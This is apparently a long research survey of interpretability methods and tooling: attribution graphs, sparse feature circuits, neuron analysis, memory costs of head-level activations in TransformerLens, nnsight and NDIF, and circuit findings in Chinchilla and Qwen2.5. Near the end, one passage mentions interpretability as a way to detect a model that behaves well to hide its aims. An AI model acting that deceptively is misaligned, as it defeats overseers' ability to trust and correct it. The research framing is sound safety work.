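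A graph with few errors can still be wrong about the mechanism, because the transcoder may produce the right values in a different way from the MLPs it replaces. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by disturbing the original model and its replacement in the same way. The effects on the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The graphs are therefore good enough to suggest experiments, which is how Ameisen and colleagues use them.

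Finally, people have to read the attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while lowering the completeness score by about 20%, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group similar features by hand, since one concept tends to be split across many features. For twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", no feature was active on all twelve. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applied attribution graphs to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3-4b-it, also relied on human experts to derive the final circuit.

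### Using only a few dictionaries

Circuit analysis may not need an SAE for every component. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that an 80-layer model would need 240 SAEs to cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. The researchers placed only four in Gemma 9B, about ten layers apart on the residual stream. Everything that later layers use must pass through the residual stream, so a circuit can't bypass these points.

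They then trained a mask over the features, much as Edge Pruning does over edges, and replaced each discarded feature with its average value at that token position. One of their circuits kept 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features in total. On all the tasks they report, the circuits found with masks were smaller and more faithful than those found with integrated gradients.

They also left out the error nodes, because including them can make a worse SAE look better when SAEs are compared by feature count. A poor SAE puts more of the information into its error, so a circuit that keeps the error nodes needs fewer features to reach the same faithfulness. Without error nodes, the 95% has to come from the listed features.

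The researchers also used one circuit to correctly predict a mistake by the model. In a task about Python dictionaries, the model has to return a person's age, or the start of an error message if the name isn't among the keys. The circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated words, whatever the word's role. So the researchers made the names values instead of keys, which meant that looking up "Ethan" should cause an error even though "Ethan" appears earlier. The model gave the correct error message a probability of 7.8% and a digit, "1", a probability of 66%.

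This method takes little compute partly because it finds only which information the model needs at four depths, not which heads or MLPs produced it. The researchers used the indirect-object task as a stress test, expecting poor results because the mechanism depends on attention. Each name needed its own feature in every SAE just to pass through, and the circuit became large and hard to analyse. The method therefore works well on the dictionary task but helps little with the behaviour that head-level methods explain best.

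### The case for plain neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argue that researchers may not need learned features for MLPs. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Researchers had turned to dictionaries of learned features because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The paper makes three claims in reply.

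They first claim that few neurons matter at any moment. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on each run increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have either a single function or one dominant function, judging by which components drive the neuron and which use its output. Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. From a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. After the researchers removed a neuron, substituting activations simulated from its description undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair.

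Neurons are attractive mainly because they are part of the model, so they need no dictionary training and introduce no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues say that attribution graphs can use neurons in place of transcoder features and still give useful insights, though they found the circuits from cross-layer transcoders easier to interpret.

The evidence is strongest where neurons are most active. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it is unrelated to a given neuron. The simulation result covers only high activations. Neurons are also less sparse than features. A model of this design probably uses well over 100,000 MLP neurons per token, so the remaining 7.8% would be on the order of 10,000 neurons, compared with about a hundred transcoder features.

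That difference matters even more for attention. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher could split an attention score into terms for pairs of neurons without the error a dictionary introduces, although the outputs of earlier heads would remain as separate terms. With 10,000 neurons on each side, one score would have about 100 million terms instead of about 10,000.

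## How software libraries handle head-level activations in large models

To test heads, neurons or features, a researcher needs software that can read and change a model's internal values during a run. In a large model, these values can fill the GPUs' memory. For attention heads, the amount of memory needed depends mostly on the form in which the library saves each head's output, and the wrong choice can make it more than 100 times larger.

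### A head's output before and after projection

TransformerLens is an open-source library for studying the internals of language models. It adds a hook, a point where a researcher can read or overwrite a value, at nearly every step of the model. The library's attention code, listed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), has two hooks for a head's output. The first comes before multiplication by the output matrix, when each head's output has $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers per token. The second comes after it, when each head's output has $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers per token, the width of the residual stream.

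The second hook works only if the researcher turns on the `use_attn_result` option. The developers left it off by default because, according to their comment, it "can easily eat through your GPU memory".

In GPT-2 small, projection makes each head's output 12 times larger, from 64 numbers to 768. At 32 bits per number, the projected outputs of all 144 heads take 442 MB on a 1,000-token prompt, which any modern GPU can hold. In Llama 3.1 405B, $d_{\text{head}}$ is 128 and $d_{\text{model}}$ is 16,384, so projection makes each output 128 times larger. These are the totals for one 1,000-token prompt at 16 bits per number:

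| What the software holds | Vectors × length, per token and layer | One layer | All 126 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 1 × 16,384 | 33 MB | 4.1 GB |
| Head outputs before projection | 128 × 128 | 33 MB | 4.1 GB |
| Head outputs after projection | 128 × 16,384 | 4.2 GB | 528 GB |
| A separate input for each query and each shared key and value | 144 × 16,384 | 4.7 GB | 594 GB |
| A separate input for every head's query, key and value | 384 × 16,384 | 12.6 GB | 1,585 GB |

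The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take 810 GB at the same precision, and its projected outputs need about two thirds as much memory. The ratio is similar for Chinchilla, which has 84 GB of projected outputs and 140 GB of weights, because both totals grow with the number of layers and the square of the model's width. On a prompt of about 1,500 tokens, the projected outputs of Llama 3.1 405B would take as much memory as its weights.

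Calculating these outputs can take far more memory than storing them. The line `(z * w).sum(-2)` multiplies each of a head's 128 numbers by a row of the output matrix, which gives 128 vectors of 16,384 numbers, then adds the vectors together. Ordinary PyTorch, the software that TransformerLens is built on, finishes the multiplication before it starts the sum, so it briefly holds a tensor (an array of numbers) 128 times larger than the result. For one layer and 1,000 tokens, this tensor takes up 537 GB, slightly more than the finished outputs of all 126 layers.

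A compiler can avoid this tensor by fusing the two steps, so that the GPU adds each product to the total as it calculates it. An ordinary matrix multiplication for each head also gives the same result without storing the products. With `use_attn_result` off, the code projects all the heads together, so it creates neither the products nor the separate outputs.

A researcher can still run into the problem after a run. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) lists the code for the library's cache of saved values. The function `compute_head_results` projects every head's saved output in the same two steps. `stack_head_results` collects the heads' contributions for direct logit attribution and can return them for a single token position, but it selects that position only after calling `compute_head_results` for every layer and position. For the final token of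 a 1,000-token prompt, the software would compute 528 GB of contributions and keep 0.5 GB.

### Separate inputs for every head

Patching an edge changes what one head reads without changing what the other heads read. TransformerLens supports this with the `use_split_qkv_input` option, which gives every head its own copies of the layer's input for its query, key and value. In Llama 3.1 405B, these copies would take 1,585 GB, or 594 GB if the software made only one copy for each shared key and value.

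TransformerLens can also ungroup shared keys and values, so that each of the 16 query heads in a group has its own. This increases the memory needed for the keys and values of all layers from 0.5 GB to 8.3 GB. Memory becomes a problem only when each ungrouped key and value also gets its own copy of the layer's input.

To test a single edge, the software can calculate the altered input for the receiving head alone, without making any of these copies. This input takes 33 MB on 1,000 tokens. The software then normalises it, multiplies it by the head's query matrix, and overwrites that head's query with the result. The other heads in the layer run as usual.

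### Projecting the gradient instead of the head

Attribution patching doesn't need the projected outputs either. Let $\Delta z$ be the change in a head's output before projection and $g$ the gradient of the metric at the attention layer's output. The estimated effect of patching the head is the projected change times the gradient:

$$\hat{I} = (W_O\, \Delta z)^{\top} g = \Delta z^{\top} (W_O^{\top} g)$$

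Projecting the head's change out to 16,384 numbers leads to the same result as projecting the gradient back into the head's own space of 128 numbers.

In a small example, let the head have two dimensions and the residual stream three:

$$W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

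Projecting the change gives (1, −2, 0), and its product with the gradient is $0.5 - 2 + 0 = -1.5$. Projecting the gradient back gives (2.5, 4), and its product with the change is $2.5 - 4 = -1.5$.

The backward pass already calculates $W_O^{\top} g$, which is the gradient with respect to the unprojected output. Reading both the value and the gradient at TransformerLens's first hook therefore gives exactly the same node scores as reading them at the second, with 4.1 GB of values instead of 528 GB. Exact patching also works at the first hook, because overwriting the unprojected output has the same effect on everything downstream as overwriting the projected one.

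Direct logit attribution can use the same identity. The software can project the difference between the vectors for "Mary" and "John" back into each head's space once, instead of projecting every head's output and comparing it with that difference. For all 16,128 heads of Llama 3.1 405B, the resulting vectors take up about 4 MB.

TransformerLens can project the contributions of MLP neurons onto a chosen direction without storing each contribution in full, which would take even more memory than it does for attention heads. Llama 3.1 405B has 53,248 neurons per layer, and their separate contributions would take 1.7 GB per token in every layer. With the `project_output_onto` option, the library multiplies the neurons' output weights by the chosen direction first, so it never creates the large tensor. The corresponding function for heads has no such option.

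### Accumulating edge scores in pieces

Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in each sender's output by the gradient at each later receiver's input. It is possible to project every receiver's gradient back into every earlier head's space, but this takes 128 times as much arithmetic per edge as multiplying the two full-width vectors. It is better to use the full-width vectors a few at a time. EAP adds an edge's scores over all token positions, so the software can work through the prompt in pieces:

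1. Run both prompts and the backward pass. Save each head's change before projection, the gradients at its query, key and value, and the residual stream, which the software needs to take gradients back through the normalisation. For Llama 3.1 405B on 1,000 tokens, these take about 13 GB.
2. Take 100 tokens and one layer of senders, and project the changes of its 128 heads to full width (0.4 GB).
3. Take one later layer and convert its saved gradients into gradients at the 144 inputs (0.5 GB).
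4. Multiply the two sets, which gives scores for all 18,432 edges between the heads of the two layers. Add the scores to a running total and discard the large vectors.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every later layer, then steps 2 to 4 for every other layer of senders and every other group of tokens.

The running total for 147 million edges takes 0.6 GB at 32 bits each. Converting the gradients again for each pair of layers roughly doubles the arithmetic, from the equivalent of six forward passes to twelve. The extra arithmetic is reasonable because it avoids more than a terabyte of storage.

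Position-aware methods save less memory this way because they can't add scores together across positions. Even without the edges inside heads, the scores for 1,000 separate positions would take about 590 GB. Edge Pruning is also harder to fit into memory, because computing each receiver's mixture from unprojected outputs would again take 128 times as much arithmetic per edge.

### Attention patterns and fused kernels

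Projected outputs grow in proportion to prompt length, but attention patterns grow with its square. Most software for running large models therefore never stores a pattern. It uses a fused attention kernel, a single GPU program that calculates the scores, the softmax and the weighted average of the values. FlashAttention is the best known.

For each query, a kernel of this kind goes through the keys in blocks and keeps three running quantities: the highest score so far, $m$; the sum of the exponentiated scores, $\ell$; and the weighted sum of the values, $r$. After a block with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$, it updates them as

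$$\ell \leftarrow e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j - m'}, \qquad r \leftarrow e^{m-m'}r + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

where $m'$ is the new highest score. After the last block, the head's output is $r/\ell$. Each score exists only briefly in the GPU's small on-chip memory, so a hook has no complete pattern to read or change.

TransformerLens instead calculates the softmax as a separate step and puts hooks on the scores before it and the pattern after it. At 16 bits, the pattern of one layer of Llama 3.1 405B takes

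$$2 \times 128 \times 8{,}192^2 \approx 17 \text{ GB}$$

on 8,192 tokens, and the scores take the same again. Half of each array is wasted, since tokens can't attend to later ones. The patterns of all 126 layers would take 2.2 TB, compared with 32 GB on a 1,000-token prompt.

During an ordinary forward pass, the software can discard each layer's attention patterns before it starts the next layer. A backward pass needs the patterns from every layer, so attribution patching with an explicit softmax requires at least 2.2 TB of memory on 8,192 tokens, even if the researcher never looks at a pattern. Fused kernels avoid this by recalculating the scores block by block during the backward pass.

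Researchers can also run the model with a fused kernel, save the queries and keys, and calculate only the patterns they need. For 8,192 tokens, the queries and keys of all layers take 36 GB. The software can then rebuild one head's complete pattern, which takes 134 MB, or the patterns of all 128 heads in a layer for a single query token, which take 2 MB. The correction for saturated attention in AtP\* also needs patterns, but only one head's at a time.

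At 100,000 tokens, even one layer's attention patterns would take 2.6 TB. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) also estimate, in *Stream*, that ordinary methods need terabytes of memory beyond this length. Their method estimates a sparse mask for each head that marks which token pairs to keep for that prompt. If each mask kept 1,000 keys per query, one layer's attention weights at 100,000 tokens would take about 26 GB, plus the positions of the keys. A researcher would still have to check that the discarded pairs don't matter, because many small attention weights can add up to a large effect.

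*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* changes the model so that it has less attention to analyse. In a preliminary test on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens, further training left about 0.4% of the attention active. On two tests of finding information hidden in long texts, the sparse model had accuracies of 0.919 and 0.922, and an ordinary version trained on the same data had 0.918 and 0.925. The paper describes interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

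### Rewritten models and wrapped ones

TransformerLens gets its detailed hooks by running its own version of each model. *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* describes how the library loads the original weights into this version, which has the same structure and hook names for more than 50 models. The library also simplifies the weights without changing the model's predictions. For example, it moves each head's value bias into a single constant for the layer. Because the attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the same amount to the head's output on every prompt, so it doesn't help a researcher work out what the head does.

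The library has several settings that save memory or compute:

- It loads weights at 32 bits by default, which would take 1.6 TB for Llama 3.1 405B. Researchers can choose 16 bits instead.
- It can split a model's layers across several GPUs.
- A run can stop at a chosen layer, for a researcher who needs only the heads before it, or start from a saved residual stream, which lets a full sweep skip the layers before each patch.
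- The researcher can move saved values to ordinary memory after a run, which frees the GPUs but makes later calculations slower.

Storing the metric from many runs can also fill the memory, because PyTorch keeps every value it might need for a backward pass. According to the cache's documentation, storing the losses in a list keeps all their activations in memory. Researchers who don't need gradients can prevent this by turning them off.

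The drawbacks of rewriting are that someone has to add each new design to the library and that converting the weights takes time. A newer part of the library, TransformerBridge, wraps the original model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and gives its parts TransformerLens's names. The bridge does not yet fully match the rewritten models, as the TransformerLens cache code shows. The function for projecting head outputs works with both, but for the bridge it first has to remove entries that have no separate dimension for heads. According to a comment in the code, the cache's helper functions depend on the internal structure of the rewritten models.

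### Remote experiments on shared models

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) found that most of the 184 interpretability papers they reviewed used models far less capable than the best open ones. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%. They suggest that engineering problems are part of the reason. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB of GPU memory just for its weights, and researchers have to adapt their experiments to software that splits the model across many machines.

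Their solution has two parts. nnsight is a library that describes an experiment separately from the model that will run it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large models loaded and runs these experiments for many users. An experiment works as follows:

1. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code that reads or changes internal values. nnsight records the operations without running them, as a list of steps and connections named an intervention graph.
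2. nnsight sends the graph to NDIF.
3. NDIF inserts the operations at the right points in the model's own computation and runs both together. With a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, many GPUs each hold a slice of the weights, and each receives the whole graph.
4. The researcher gets back only the values that the code marked for saving.

An experiment can't use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same run, because the graph would depend on its own result. Otherwise, researchers can write the same interventions they would on their own machine, including ones that use gradients.

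nnsight gives access to the inputs and outputs of every module in the original code. The module that applies the output matrix takes the joined outputs of all the heads in a layer as its input. In Llama 3.1 405B, a researcher can divide this vector of 16,384 numbers into 128 pieces, one for each head. The original code never calculates each head's projected output separately, so nothing stores it unless the researcher asks for it. The attention pattern isn't available if the model uses a fused kernel.

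Calculating scores on the server also avoids sending large tensors over a network. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested NDIF over a connection of about 60 MB per second. At that speed, the unprojected outputs of Llama 3.1 405B's heads on 1,000 tokens would take over a minute to arrive, and the projected outputs would take nearly two and a half hours. The scores for all the heads total only 65 KB, at one score per head. Petals, an earlier system that spreads a model across volunteers' computers, has to send the residual stream to the researcher and back for each change. NDIF was much faster than Petals at activation patching, but about equally fast at running a model without changes.

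Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also timed how long four libraries took to patch a batch of 32 indirect-object examples on a single machine. For Llama 3.1 8B, all four took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds. On GPT-2 XL, TransformerLens took nearly three times as long as the others, although the researchers describe the libraries' speeds as comparable for all the models they tried. TransformerLens also took about three to four times as long as the others to load Llama 3.1 8B, probably because it has to convert the weights.

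In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on a researcher's own machine but was negligible on NDIF, where the model was already loaded. NDIF added a roughly constant delay to each experiment and was faster overall for models with at least 3 billion parameters. These timings are for single experiments. In a sweep of thousands of patches, a researcher loads the model only once, so NDIF's advantage in loading time shrinks, and sending each patch as a separate request would repeat the delay.

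NDIF doesn't give access to closed models, though Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer a similar service without revealing their weights. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets its researchers add hooks to large models. Garçon runs arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model for safety.

### Libraries for edges

The code that accompanies EAP-IG runs on TransformerLens and turns on both of the resource-intensive options, projected head outputs and split inputs. It saves the full-width change of every sender. When the backward pass reaches a receiver, the code multiplies that receiver's gradient by the saved changes and adds the results to a table of scores, so it doesn't store all the receivers' gradients together.

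For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the saved changes take 8.7 MB per token, so a batch of ten 100-token prompts needs 8.7 GB. Llama 3.1 405B would need 533 MB per token, or 533 GB for the same batch. EAP-IG doesn't inherently require this much memory, because the software could save the unprojected changes and expand them in pieces.

AutoCircuit (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) can find circuits with several methods and test them with different kinds of replacement values. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) used it to run EAP-IG with five steps on GPT-Neo-125M. This model has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, and the percentages in the paper fit a total of 32,491 edges. That total requires AutoCircuit to have treated each head's query, key and value as separate inputs.

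The researchers looked for the parts of the model that make it start reciting a passage from its training data and those that keep it reciting. A 141-edge circuit for the decision to start reached a faithfulness of 0.95 and also worked for continuing. The circuits for continuing did much worse at the decision to start. AutoCircuit's options for replacement values were useful here, because the 141-edge circuit had poor faithfulness when the researchers used zeros or averages instead of matched counterfactuals. Even with this small model, limited computing resources kept them from repeating all their tests on other kinds of text.

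### Feature graphs with offloading

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library that Anthropic released for drawing attribution graphs of open models. The library stores transcoder feature activations instead of separate outputs for each head. Hanna and colleagues tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source work on feature circuits.

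The transcoders are the main memory problem because they are often much larger than the model. Each has a decoder, a matrix that holds every feature's output direction. Transcoders commonly have 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream. At that ratio, the decoders for Qwen3-14B (40 layers, 5,120 residual stream dimensions) would take about 67 GB at 16 bits, compared with about 30 GB for the model. circuit-tracer leaves the decoders on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models.

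The graph can also become too large, because it is a table of the effect of every node on every other node, and the number of active features grows with prompt length. With 100 active features per token, a 100-token prompt has 10,000 features and a table of 0.4 GB at 32 bits. A 1,000-token prompt would need 40 GB. The library therefore lets researchers limit the number of nodes whose inputs it traces. By default, it also starts from at most ten possible next tokens, and uses fewer if those account for 95% of the probability.

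Circuit-tracer can run on either TransformerLens or nnsight. TransformerLens is the default and supports only models that someone has added to it. With nnsight, circuit-tracer works with any language model on Hugging Face, but it is slower and can't move parts of the model off the GPU while it builds a graph. It is also built for models that fit on one GPU. Hanna and colleagues planned to connect it to NDIF, which would let researchers use larger machines, but they would still need transcoders for the larger models.

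### Gradients on several GPUs and on compressed weights

| Library | What it stores | What it calculates or loads when needed | Gradients | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | The hooked values | Projected head outputs, if requested | Yes, including across GPUs | 14 billion parameters, through circuit-tracer |
| nnsight with NDIF | Only the values marked for saving | Everything else | Yes, but published timings cover only patching | 66 billion in timings; NDIF has also hosted a 405-billion model |
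| EAP-IG code | Every sender's change at full width | Receivers' gradients, as the backward pass reaches them | Required | 8 billion |
| AutoCircuit | Every sender's output at full width | Each receiver's mixture of clean and counterfactual inputs | Required for EAP-IG | 125 million, in Lasy and colleagues' study |
| circuit-tracer | Active features and the effects between nodes | Decoders, from disk | Required, on one GPU | 14 billion |

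When TransformerLens splits a model's layers between GPUs, PyTorch automatically passes gradients back from one GPU to the previous one. The GPUs mostly work one after another, so splitting the layers makes room for a larger model without making it much faster. NDIF instead divides each layer of its largest models between GPUs, which can then work at the same time.

A backward pass also needs memory for values that the researcher didn't request. In Llama 3.1 405B, the values stored for the MLPs alone take about 40 GB on a 1,000-token prompt. Software can instead store only the residual stream at each layer, which takes 4.1 GB, and recalculate the rest one layer at a time during the backward pass. This adds about one forward pass of compute.

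Compressing the weights of Llama 3.1 405B to 4 bits would reduce them from 810 GB to about 203 GB, so they would fit on three 80 GB GPUs instead of eleven. Attribution patching can still work on the compressed model because it needs gradients for the activations, not the weights. QLoRA, a common way to fine-tune compressed models, passes gradients through frozen 4-bit weights.

TransformerLens has code for loading 4-bit models, but requesting projected head outputs from one should cause an error. With compressed weights, the library multiplies all the heads by the output matrix at once, then tries to add up separate head outputs that don't exist. The listing shows that the library's automated tests never ran these lines. The unprojected outputs are still available and are enough for attribution patching. But the scores would describe the compressed model, so a researcher would need to confirm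 the most important heads at full precision before drawing conclusions about the original.

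## What head-level analysis has shown in larger models

In GPT-2 small, the indirect-object circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, and Wang and colleagues explained what most of them do. If circuits stay that small as models grow, a researcher who finds the right heads in a large model will have only a few dozen to explain. If circuits grow with the model, even a search that took no compute would return too many heads for anyone to understand. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, found circuits in CodeLlama-13B with over a thousand edges each and examined only a small region of one by hand.

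Published head counts are hard to compare because each study uses its own rule for when to stop counting. The largest model in the studies below is Chinchilla, from 2022.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, partly because smaller models in the same family can't do it. They used MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high school biology to accounting, with four options labelled A to D. With five solved examples in the prompt, three models of the Chinchilla family had these accuracies, where guessing would give 25%:

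| Parameters | Scored by the letter | Scored by the text of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model seems to contain some of the answers but can't match them to letters. To check this, Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that require no factual knowledge, only picking the option that matches a given word. The two smaller models used the prompt to narrow the answer to A, B, C or D, but did no better than chance at choosing among the four. The researchers suspect that the ability appears only in large models because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is hard. They studied how the model produces the right letter, not how it recalls the facts.

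They ran Chinchilla on 128 questions from six MMLU topics that it answers particularly well, this time without solved examples. For every head and MLP, they calculated the direct contribution $\Delta$ to the logit of each letter, then subtracted the average over the four letters from the contribution to the correct one:

$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = \Delta_{\text{correct}} - \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\Delta_A + \Delta_B + \Delta_C + \Delta_D\right)$$

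In a made-up example, a head that adds 2.0 to the correct letter and 0.4 to each of the other three has a net effect of $2.0 - 0.8 = 1.2$, where 0.8 is the mean across all four letters. A head that adds 2.0 to every letter has a net effect of zero. The measure therefore leaves out heads that only help the model recognise that it should answer with a letter.

A few nodes had moderately large net effects, and many more had small ones. The top 45 nodes, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Those 32 heads are 0.6% of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads, while the indirect-object circuit includes 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small. The two percentages measure different things because the 45 nodes are only the end of the multiple-choice circuit, and the total excludes nodes that consistently have a negative effect on the right answer.

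Direct attribution takes one run per question, so the researchers used it to shortlist 45 of the 5,200 heads and MLPs and needed exact patching only for those. They copied each node's output from one question into a run on another and measured how far this moved the model towards the first question's answer. These total effects matched the direct effects only loosely. The two nodes with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. They suggested that later parts of the model might weaken logits that are too strong, but they didn't test this.

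Copying all 45 nodes together worked much better, and the model recovered most of its accuracy on the first question even though its prompt contained the second. This shows that these nodes carry the answer near the end of the computation, but it doesn't show how the answer reached them.

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the 32 heads by their attention patterns at the final token. The boundaries between the types are not sharp.

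| Type of head | Where it mostly attends | Likely function |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | The label of the right answer | Copies that letter to the output |
| Uniform | All four labels about equally | Unclear |
| Single letter | One fixed label, whatever the answer | Can't choose an answer alone, but several might do so together |
| Amplification | The last few tokens | Strengthens information that is already there |

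Most of the 13 MLPs are specialised too. They strongly raise one or two of the letters when those are correct, but do little for the others or make the result worse. So part of Chinchilla's performance comes from components that each work for only some of the answers.

The correct letter heads attend to labels, not to the text of the answers. A label comes before its text, and attention only moves information forwards, so the label "A" can't contain any information about whether answer A is right. The model must get this information from somewhere else. A preliminary search pointed to heads that the researchers named content gatherers, above all head 18 in layer 24, whose total effect was much larger than its direct effect. They proposed this circuit:

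1. MLPs in the early and middle layers write information about each label at the label's position.
2. Content gatherers attend from the final token to the text of the correct answer and move information about it to the final token.
3. Correct letter heads use that information in their queries to find the matching label, then copy its letter to the output.
4. Amplification heads strengthen the result.

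Lieberum and colleagues did not confirm every connection in this account, but they found largely the same nodes when they repeated the analysis on the questions that need no knowledge.

### Finding heads and understanding them

The existing methods worked on a 70-billion-parameter model with little change, and they found heads with recognisable attention patterns. Working out what information those heads use was harder. Lieberum and colleagues collected the queries and keys of the correct letter heads on 1,024 questions and split each vector into its average ($\bar{q}$ or $\bar{k}$) and the remainder for that question ($q'$ or $k'$). An attention score then has three parts:

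$$(\bar{q} + q') \cdot \bar{k} \;+\; \bar{q} \cdot k' \;+\; q' \cdot k'$$

The first part is the same for all four labels, so it can't favour one answer. In practice, only the last part contained much information about which answer was right. This suggests that the query specifies which label to find and the keys identify the labels.

The researchers then compressed the remainders with singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Each head has 128 dimensions, but three directions captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variation, and the heads worked as well with the compressed queries and keys as with the full ones. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys formed four clusters arranged as a tetrahedron, one for each letter, and the queries pointed towards the cluster of the right answer. The number three is unsurprising, since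 the centres of any four clusters fit into three dimensions once their average is removed.

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three directions represented a label's place in a list, such as "second item". They tested this by changing the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Other separators between the options, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, instead of A to D | The compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
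| The numbers 1 to 4 instead of letters | Chinchilla did the task badly, and the correct letter heads seemed not to contribute |

When random letters replaced A, B, C and D as labels, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter. The heads therefore seem to combine a general feature for place in a list with something specific to those four letters. The list feature may instead be weaker for unusual labels because few such lists appeared in the training data. Patching worked between questions of different lengths, which partly rules out the simpler explanation that the heads attend to a fixed position in the prompt.

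They also tried to describe a correct letter head in a few lines of pseudocode, which compares the number of the correct item with the number of each label and copies the label that matches. They call the pseudocode correct only to a first approximation, and it can't be used to predict how the head would behave if the labels were 1, 2, C and D.

The explanation was already incomplete after a change of labels, which is a serious limitation for safety work. Lieberum and colleagues hoped that detailed knowledge of a model's reasoning could help detect a model that behaves well in order to hide its aims, and such a check has to remain valid on inputs that differ from the ones studied. They examined the heads only on multiple-choice questions, so the heads may have other functions on ordinary text, like the head with three functions in Luger and colleagues' HeadVis study. Lieberum and colleagues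 described their results as relatively noisy and at times contradictory, and the work as labour-intensive.

### Grouped-query attention and compact circuits

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that attention design is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a model's circuits are. The study compares two families of open models, Pythia, in which every head has its own keys and values, and Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. Venkatesh ranked the heads, zeroed them one after another from the top, and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance on a task.

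| Model | Indirect objects | Repeated random tokens | Facts that all models in the family know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia-160M can't do the repeated-token task, so its removal count there means little. In every other comparison, Qwen2.5 needed fewer removals than Pythia. Venkatesh points out that most frontier models share keys and values in some way, and concludes that these models may be much easier to analyse than researchers assume.

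The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. The prompts for factual recall also differed, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen2.5 answering questions.

A removal also silences a different number of query heads in each family. In Qwen2.5, setting a shared value to zero silences every query head that uses it, six in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven in the other two. For indirect objects, the five top-ranked heads in each Qwen2.5 model all belong to the same group. One removal there silences more query heads than the two to five removals in Pythia, so the comparison reverses when counting query heads instead of removals. For repeated tokens, six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could silence between 7 and 42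 query heads, depending on how many groups they affect, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Only the gap in factual recall is too large to be explained by this difference in what a removal silences.

A more basic problem is that the measure counts how few removals break a behaviour, not how many heads produce it. If ten heads pass information along a chain, removing any one can break the chain, so the count is one. Andersen and colleagues used path patching to find 121 heads in the indirect-object circuit of Qwen2.5-7B, the same model in which Venkatesh destroyed the behaviour with one removal. Both results can be correct, but a researcher who wants to explain the behaviour may still need to examine all 121 heads.

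In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the same group of heads mattered most for both identifying indirect objects and recalling facts. The group is in layer 0, whose only input is the token embeddings, so removing it may damage the input to all later layers instead of disabling a circuit for one task. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the removal reversed the preference for the right name, changing the logit difference from 1.37 to −1.03. Venkatesh also removed random heads from the middle layers as a control. This did no damage, but it doesn't show whether removing the layer-0 group would also break unrelated tasks.

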